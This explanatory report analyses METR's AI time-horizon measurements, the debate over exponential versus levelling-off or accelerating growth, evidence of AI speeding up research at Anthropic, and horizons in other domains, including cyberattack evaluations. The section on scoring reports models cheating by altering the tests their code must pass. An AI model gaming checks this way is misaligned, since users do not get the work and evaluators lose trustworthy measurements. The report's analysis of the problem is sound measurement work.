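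A fuller check came in November 2026 from a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's calculation treats each human time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
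| Include the uncertainty in human times | confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Shift human times by as much as individuals typically differ | horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | horizons 28% to 47% longer |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed attempts lengthens the horizons because an average of successes leaves out people who worked on a task without finishing it, which makes the task look quicker than it is. At one doubling every four months, an error of 2.3 times is equivalent to less than five months of progress.

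This is the work of one person, who used AI to write nearly all of the code, though the code is public. It also leaves out a possible source of bias. If stronger engineers tended to take on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for a typical engineer. METR would then be underestimating the horizons of recent models, and the true growth would be faster than it reports. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this.

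METR's task times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist in the relevant field might work up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 10-hour horizon would equal one hour of a specialist's time. If specialists were ten times faster on every task, a horizon measured in their time would reach any given length about 13 months later, assuming it doubles every four months.

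### Half-right, mostly right and cheating

A model that fails at half its tasks is of limited use unless someone can quickly identify the failures. The 80% time horizon is a stricter measure. Mythos Preview's is 4 hours, compared with at least 16 hours for 50% success. If time horizons double every four months, this gap is equivalent to at least eight months of progress.

Witkin and Metavert both report that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. This is reassuring, but weaker evidence than two separate measurements, because METR reads both numbers off the same fitted curve. If the curve's steepness stays about the same across models, the two horizons have to rise together. They would grow at different rates only if models' reliability at short tasks improved much faster or slower than their ability to do long ones.

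At 99% reliability, the feasible tasks are shorter still. In the worked example, the model with a one-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. Reliability this high is hard to measure because one flawed task or scoring error in a hundred can account for the entire 1% of failures.

Scoring becomes harder when models cheat. A scoring program checks for a certain result, and a model may produce that result without doing the work, for example by altering the test its code has to pass. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on long tasks to be illegitimate.

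Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 attempts at one-hour tasks, and 8 of those passes (16%) involved cheating. There are three ways to score them:

| Treatment of the 8 attempts | Success rate | 50% time horizon, on the worked example's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 50% | 60 minutes |
| Leave out | 46% | about 50 minutes |
| Count as failures | 42% | about 43 minutes |

Counting attempts where the model cheats as failures seems right for predicting what the model will do when a user gives it the task, because the user doesn't get the work. It may still underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to finish the task honestly. In this example, the choice changes the horizon by less than half a doubling. But if newer models cheat more often than older ones, counting those attempts as successes would make progress look faster than it is.

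Models may also have seen some answers during training. According to Witkin, about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families that METR used, and in 21 of them either the solutions or the tasks were public. This makes memorisation possible but does not show that it happened, and public tasks are a much smaller concern when their solutions are not public. If all models benefit equally, the effect on the trend is small, but newer models may have trained on more of this material.

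### How general the measure is

All the recent models on METR's chart are general-purpose, and none was built specifically for METR's tasks. In this respect, the time horizon is much closer to the original claim about general AI than a chess rating is. However, it mostly measures software engineering, which METR concentrates on because success is clear and a model can check its own work as it goes.

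METR's paper listed five ways in which its tasks differ from most real work:

- A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and judgments of value.
- The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone else.
- Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently.
- A single mistake is rarely costly.
- The setting stays the same unless the model changes it.

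METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors of this kind. On the messier half, no model in the March 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the paper's main result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do. His argument is a good reason not to treat a one-hour horizon as the ability to do an hour of ordinary office work. But the most recent model in that paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

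Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody has decided exactly what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Measuring how long a task takes misses much of this. If a person spends two hours on a report, mostly finding out what the reader wants, a model that writes the same report from complete instructions has done a different task.

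The November update begins to address this gap by including AI research tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, but that models were weaker on tasks that require judgment. The doubling time of 3.6 months should therefore not be read as a rate for cognitive work in general.

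## Whether the curve is exponential, levelling off or speeding up

METR's chart looks exponential so far, but so would the early part of a logistic curve or a short stretch of superexponential growth. Researchers have fitted all three kinds of curve to METR's data and disagree about which one AI progress is following.

### Why early data can't settle the shape

If r is the growth rate of a logistic curve when it is still far below its ceiling K, its growth rate at level Q is

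growth rate = r × (1 − Q/K)

The quantity still grows at 90% of its initial rate when it reaches 10% of the ceiling, and at 50% of that rate when it reaches half the ceiling. The table applies the formula to a quantity that initially doubles every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4.0 months |
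| 10% | 90% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 75% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months |
| 75% | 25% | 16 months |
| 90% | 10% | 40 months |

Once the quantity reaches half its maximum, it cannot double again, so the last three doubling times only show how slow the growth has become.

This slowdown is hard to detect early. In the example, the quantity takes about 13 months to go from 10% to 50% of the ceiling. By then, it is only one doubling below the exponential curve that fit its early growth. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers nearly four doublings. A measurement that imprecise can't show whether the horizon is still growing exponentially or is already halfway to a ceiling.

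### The case for levelling off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's curve might soon flatten. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had tried the same kind of curve and found an inflection point, after which the number of hours the horizon gains each month starts to shrink, far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

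Their curve typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. The comparison favours their curve because it has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential, and because they fitted it to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. Missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds 4 to the total, while missing a three-hour horizon by 10% adds 324. The team acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested the curve only on the data used to fit it. They presented it as a plausible alternative and said continued exponential growth was plausible too.

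They also offered an explanation for why growth might look exponential shortly before it flattens. In their second model, a language model's horizon H is the product of its base ability B and a boost from reasoning R:

H = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B and R each follow a logistic curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and R is zero for models that don't reason before answering. The fitted model puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. As base ability levelled off, reasoning kept the product growing. On this account, exponential growth can continue only if researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and the team leaves open whether they will.

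Epoch AI's results independently support treating reasoning separately, because its best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. But both lines are straight, so they don't support the plateau. The team's mathematics is also less help than it first appears. They proved that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then more and more slowly until it levels off after the last. METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024, which the theorem doesn't predict. The fitted model can match this faster growth only because it lets reasoning improve on a steeper curve of its own.

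The single logistic curve no longer fits the data. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection date with a horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling can't have been much above six hours. METR then measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends below six hours, but the result for Mythos Preview is too high for that ceiling.

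The two-part model is harder to rule out, because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026. Results since then are evidence against an early plateau. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score was on trend in September, and METR's November update found that horizons were still growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. But the slowdown would be gradual at first, so a few months of results are a weak test of it.

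### Whether growth depends on compute

Progress might also slow because developers can't keep expanding computing power at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that time horizons would return to growing more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is the main way developers teach models to reason.

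As long as reinforcement learning uses only a small part of training compute, developers can expand it much faster than the total. Suppose it starts at 4% and grows 25-fold a year, while total compute grows fivefold. Its share will be 20% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, it can't grow faster than the total.

Growth in the total may slow as well. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the time horizon depends only on training compute and lengthens by the same factor each time compute doubles. This leaves out better algorithms, which also contributed to progress. If the growth of training compute fell from 5x a year to 2.5x, the recent rate for quarterly chip supply, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 6.3 months. The horizon would still grow exponentially, and in this simple case it would level off only if compute stopped growing. The dependence on compute is therefore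 a good reason to expect a longer doubling time if data centre construction slows, but a weaker reason to expect a plateau.

### Knowing that a curve must flatten doesn't say when

Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve but says this doesn't help predict the next few years. His examples include United Nations forecasters who kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters who kept expecting solar power growth to stall. He groups the logistic fit to METR's data with these forecasts because the next model released was well above the fitted curve.

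He also gives the airspeed record as an example of a real plateau. It rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. He thinks a good engineer could have predicted the limit of the last generation, and a good economist that nobody would pay for another. The best way to forecast a plateau is therefore to understand what drives the growth. Someone who expects AI to level off soon should be able to say which input will run out, or why no new method will replace reasoning when its gains shrink.

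For anyone who can't do this, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a trend of unknown cause will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is A years old, the chance that it will end within the next t years is

t / (A + t)

If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend is seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

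This number depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began with reasoning models in 2024, it is only two years old, and the rule gives a 50% chance that it ends within the next two. The rule also doesn't predict whether progress will slow down or speed up when the trend ends. It is a fair answer to someone who expects a plateau merely because all growth stops eventually, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about compute, data or research methods.

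### Four curves that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that METR's data can't settle the shape of the curve. METR's calculation treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss instead gave each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes people and partly on chance. Moss then estimated the tasks' difficulty and the models' ability together, using four different curves to describe how ability grows over time. Ability is measured on a scale similar to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

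| Ability over time | What happens to the time horizon | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | exponential growth | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | growth can be slower or faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
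| Quadratic | superexponential growth | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | levels off | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages, with 95% intervals in brackets. All four curves fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The straight line and the quadratic are ten months apart on when the horizon will reach one month, and more than two and a half years apart on when it will reach 125 years. On the S-curve, the horizon is unlikely to reach either length.

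Assuming that growth is exponential, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That narrow range can give a false impression of certainty, because it depends on the disputed assumption that growth is exponential. The power law could have curved either way, and it curved towards faster growth. This is some evidence against a gradual slowdown, but it doesn't rule out an S-curve, because a power law has no ceiling. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it.

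The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exactly known. In the forum discussion, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. Most of the longest tasks have only estimates.

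Moss also claimed that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long, since the hardest tasks of a given length pull down the average success rate. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation because it includes every attempt at every task of that length. Moss then agreed that the post had described METR's method wrongly. The dispute is mainly about the level of the 80% horizon and has much less bearing on the shape of its growth.

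Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 analysis found that difficulty barely rises from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, but they don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly. The flat stretch in difficulty therefore distorts the conversion into hours in the middle of the record but does not create the overall trend.

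The same conversion could cause more trouble in future, because nobody knows how difficulty changes for tasks longer than about a day. If month-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement in the models could raise the horizon on METR's chart from a day to a month. Growth would then look superexponential even though ability was improving at the same pace as before. If difficulty instead rises steeply after the first day, the horizon could stall while the models kept improving.

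### Why the time horizon might go to infinity

METR's original paper on time horizons, from March 2025, gave a logical reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually. An AI that could complete at least half of the tasks people can do, however long they were, would have an infinite 50% time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, time horizons must have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

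Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this because planning and correcting errors are general skills. A model that has learned them well enough to finish projects of several weeks should also be able to finish projects of several months.

The earlier calculation for long chains of steps shows how error correction could have this effect, if we count only the mistakes that the model fails to correct. Suppose it makes one mistake in every 100 steps:

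| Share of mistakes the model corrects | Uncorrected errors | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100 steps | about 69 steps |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | about 690 steps |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 steps |
| all | none | no limit |

If the uncorrected share falls by the same factor each year, the horizon grows exponentially. It grows faster only if the share falls by a larger factor each year, and it becomes infinite only when no fatal mistake goes uncorrected.

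METR's argument is valid, but it doesn't establish when growth will speed up or that it already has. Long projects may also require abilities that short ones don't. In the ten-part profile of general ability, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which matter far more in a project of several months than in one that takes an afternoon. An infinite horizon would also exaggerate the final improvement. Going from correcting 99.9% of mistakes to correcting all of them would make the horizon infinite, even though the gain may be small on any scale of ability.

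### AI that speeds up AI research

According to the feedback argument, AI research could accelerate because better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI sooner, and the cycle repeats. However, new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of making the next improvement.

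Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, turns this condition into a model. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. The level of AI technology, A, changes at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The larger β is, the more quickly ideas become harder to find.

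AI can increase R by becoming more capable, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, so that it gets more research done with the same computing power. Neither is enough alone. If AI does 80% of a research project instantly but people still need as long as before for the other 20%, the project goes only five times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. And if AI becomes able to do every task without becoming more efficient, the developer has to spread the same computing power across more tasks.

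Sustained acceleration requires both of these returns to be greater than 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η measures how quickly efficiency rises with the level of technology, and μ measures how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The value of σ, between 0 and 1, reflects how easily more output on one research task can make up for less on another. When efficiency returns are above the break-even point of 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the automated research that the same computing power can supply, which is more than the next doubling requires.

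Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency returns of 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain numbers at random. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. The acceleration never sustains itself when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, but it does 85% of the time when efficiency progress is in the fastest fifth.

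The 49% reflects how little the available estimates tell us, so it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast. The capability figure relies on METR's time horizons and on an assumption about how many research tasks are very long. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten across sources. The model also leaves out two possible bottlenecks, the computing power needed to train new models and to run experiments. It does show that longer time horizons alone don't guarantee an accelerating cycle, because the cost of running AI also has to fall fast enough.

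### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was the first detailed public assessment by an outside group of whether this feedback had begun at a leading laboratory. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

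The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's overall judgment that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

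METR thinks that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, but calls this figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress would otherwise have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

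Other evidence of AI's contribution is weaker. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight, because respondents had put little effort into them and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

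Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about the code is a large one. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments still take time and computing power.

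#### Rival explanations

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the measured acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable changes to METR's analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the estimate may have fallen because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

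The result also depends on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher one by including newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. This would fit the public ECI record, which has stayed close to a straight line since September 2024. Outsiders can't yet test the unreleased models to see whether the jump has become a lasting change of pace.

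Progress may also have sped up for reasons other than AI, and METR thinks such reasons probably played a large part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs, such as more staff, more experiments and better training data, could have contributed. Infobae also reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the later change. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models improved at other work.

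#### The redactions

Readers can't weigh most of these possibilities for themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision because he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI affects research.

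The redactions make the study hard to verify, but they don't suggest that METR exaggerated to please its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

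Even if the 1.9 figure is exactly right, it does not establish superexponential growth, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. The doubling time could have shortened once and then held steady, making growth exponential both before and after the change. METR considers further acceleration a significant risk because it saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study.

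### What would tell the three readings apart

The curves will become easier to tell apart with time. Each curve in the table starts at 1 with a doubling time of about four months. The logistic curve has a ceiling ten times the starting level, and on the superexponential curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from the start | Levelling off | Exponential | Superexponential |
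|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 4.7 | 8 | 10.5 |
| 18 | 7.2 | 22.6 | 51 |
| 24 | 8.8 | 64 | 415 |

After a year, the highest value is only 2.2 times the lowest, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. After two years, it is 47 times the lowest. A higher ceiling or a weaker acceleration would take longer to detect. More tasks that take people several days or weeks, with those times measured, would make each estimate more precise and allow earlier detection.

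If progress were levelling off, doubling times would lengthen from one generation of models to the next at several companies. The tests would have to include many tasks that the best models still failed, since a curve can also flatten when a test runs out of hard tasks. If the slowdown followed slower growth in computing power, it would support the compute argument. That argument would be much weaker if the horizon kept doubling at the same rate after growth in computing power slowed.

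If growth is steadily exponential, the doubling time should stay roughly constant over several more doublings. Superexponential growth would require doubling times to shorten repeatedly, and the case for it would be more convincing if the ECI also bent upwards. If only the time horizon accelerated, the likely explanation would be that longer tasks were not much harder for AI.

To attribute an acceleration to feedback, researchers would also need to know how quickly AI was becoming more efficient and how much developers were spending on staff, experiments and training. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration can sustain itself, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. If Anthropic releases the models behind METR's estimate, Epoch AI could do a simpler check by testing whether they are above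 the trend that public models have followed since 2024.

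## How the growth rate differs between kinds of task

METR's curve mostly tracks software work, and other abilities may improve at different rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined this by converting public scores on nine existing benchmarks into task lengths. It included only benchmarks with published scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

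### From test scores to task lengths

METR normally fits its curve to a separate result for every task, but most published scores are a single percentage for a whole benchmark. When a benchmark had separate scores for easier and harder questions, METR estimated both the time horizon and β, the steepness of the curve. Otherwise it assumed a β of 0.6, the average for its software tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score. At that β, the odds of success fall by about 45% each time task length doubles.

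Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 5-minute, 20-minute and 80-minute tasks. A model with a 40-minute horizon should complete 86%, 65% and 35% of them respectively, an average of 62%. METR would therefore convert an overall score of 62% into a horizon of 40 minutes. If the true β were 0.3, the same score would correspond to a horizon of 66 minutes. When METR tried the shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

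The estimates of how long the tasks take humans were often rough. For MATH, a set of competition problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, METR used the times that a staff member preparing for job interviews had taken on similar problems. If the person timed is equally slow on every question, the horizons change but the doubling time doesn't. Misjudging how much longer hard questions take than easy ones is worse, because it also changes the doubling time.

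### Levels and growth rates in 2025

| Kind of task | Tests | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and research | METR's own tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months since 2024 |
| Programming puzzles, competition maths and science questions | LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter than in the rows above | similar to the rows above |
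| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | not directly comparable, because it counts driving time | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful value | none |

METR's software tasks were therefore not an outlier among tests of intellectual work. But doubling times of 2 to 6 months span a wide range of growth rates, from 64x to 4x a year.

Computer use was 50-fold behind, but its growth rate was no lower. That gap is between five and six doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Driving had a much lower growth rate, about 1.5x a year.

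METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This supports the exponential reading, but less strongly than it may seem, because people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. METR warns that this could have left slower fields out of its sample.

METR's November 2026 update changed the software figures to a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A January note by METR (2026) on the limits of time horizons still cited the gap of 40 to 100 times for computer use. That gap may well have changed, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains in computer use over Opus 5. OSWorld is poorly suited to measuring the change because its tasks are short. According to Epoch AI, people take a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeed about 73% of the time.

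To see the problem, suppose every task took exactly two minutes and β were 0.6:

| Score | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 1 minute |
| 90% | about 25 minutes |
| 99% | almost 7 hours |

The last figure would describe a model that had never attempted a task longer than two minutes. Many of METR's 2025 horizons are less extreme extrapolations of this kind.

Growth rates are also hard to compare when the horizons differ in length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute software tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. If computer use follows the same pattern, which nobody has shown, its horizon could rise from 2 minutes to 30 with only a modest improvement in the models. Computer use would then seem to be catching up quickly even if it was improving no faster than software.

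### Tasks for which length is the wrong measure

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder, which is barely true of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, longer than any video in the test.

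To check whether long videos just contained a lot of irrelevant footage, METR ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. The model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, a change too small to distinguish from zero. METR's explanation is that a question about an hour of video often needs no more steps of reasoning than a question about a minute.

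Price is no better as a substitute for difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model did not correlate significantly with what the jobs paid. This is odd, because a job that pays more should usually take longer, and METR's January note has no explanation for it. Nobody can express progress in such fields as a doubling of task length, whether that progress is fast or slow.

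### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured task lengths in cybersecurity in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by working out how a program operates without its source code. Experts timed themselves on just over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. AISI reports horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes.

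In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of 2.8x a year. In February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months, or 5.9x a year. Leaving out any single model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February estimate did not depend on one model. The next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were both well above the trend. AISI considers it unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

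The tests are now too easy to settle this. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens.

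AISI also runs two longer simulated attacks, which it leaves out of the trend because there are so few. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps through a corporate network. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access. The results are good evidence that models can carry out a long plan, but they don't show how well the models would do against a company that monitors its systems.

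AISI calculates that METR's time horizons for software tasks at 80% success have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, excluding Mythos Preview. Horizons for cyber and software tasks have therefore grown at similar rates. The two fields share many skills, so this similarity is less surprising than one between software and nursing would be.

### Driving and handling objects

METR's driving estimate uses reports of how far Tesla cars travel before the driver has to take over. METR converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gave the two equal weight. If failures occur at a constant rate, with an average of m minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is

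P(t) = e^(−t/m)

This probability is 50% when t is about 0.69m, so a car that needs help once an hour on average has a 50% time horizon of about 42 minutes.

The data come from volunteers, who may switch the software on only where they expect it to work. A bigger problem is that the data cover only Tesla. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed for a comparison. Tesla's software is also a narrow system, so the 20-month doubling time is evidence about one approach to driving, not about general-purpose models in the physical world.

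For those models, there are too few results to show a trend. METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. GPT-5, which came out at around the same time, had a software time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes by METR's figures. The jump in Claude Fable's score on the simulated robot test RoboDojo suggests that robot control can also improve quickly. However, that jump is based on only two scores, and the test is a simulation, where a robot arm can fail thousands of times without damage.

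### Tasks that need judgment

All these measurements rely on a clear standard of success. Kinniment and colleagues reported the 3.6-month doubling in a time-horizon update whose title also describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added two tasks with no such standard. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the second, the models themselves scored philosophical arguments.

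According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. The summary also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if an evaluation could clear the bar without being useful, but Newsroom America does not explain where METR set the bar.

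The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had tried something similar in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release. One task used a collection of conceptual arguments that already had ratings, and another was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training time determines who wins the contest, but careful readers may disagree about the quality of an argument.

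Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but it doesn't give a growth rate, because these are ranks, like the levels in the "Levels of AGI" grid. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Judgment may therefore be improving slowly or quickly, but neither has been proven.

### Why work that can be checked improves fastest

The usual explanation for the uneven progress is reinforcement learning, which works only if something can check each of the model's attempts. A program can check code by running tests, and mathematics by comparing the answer with a known solution.

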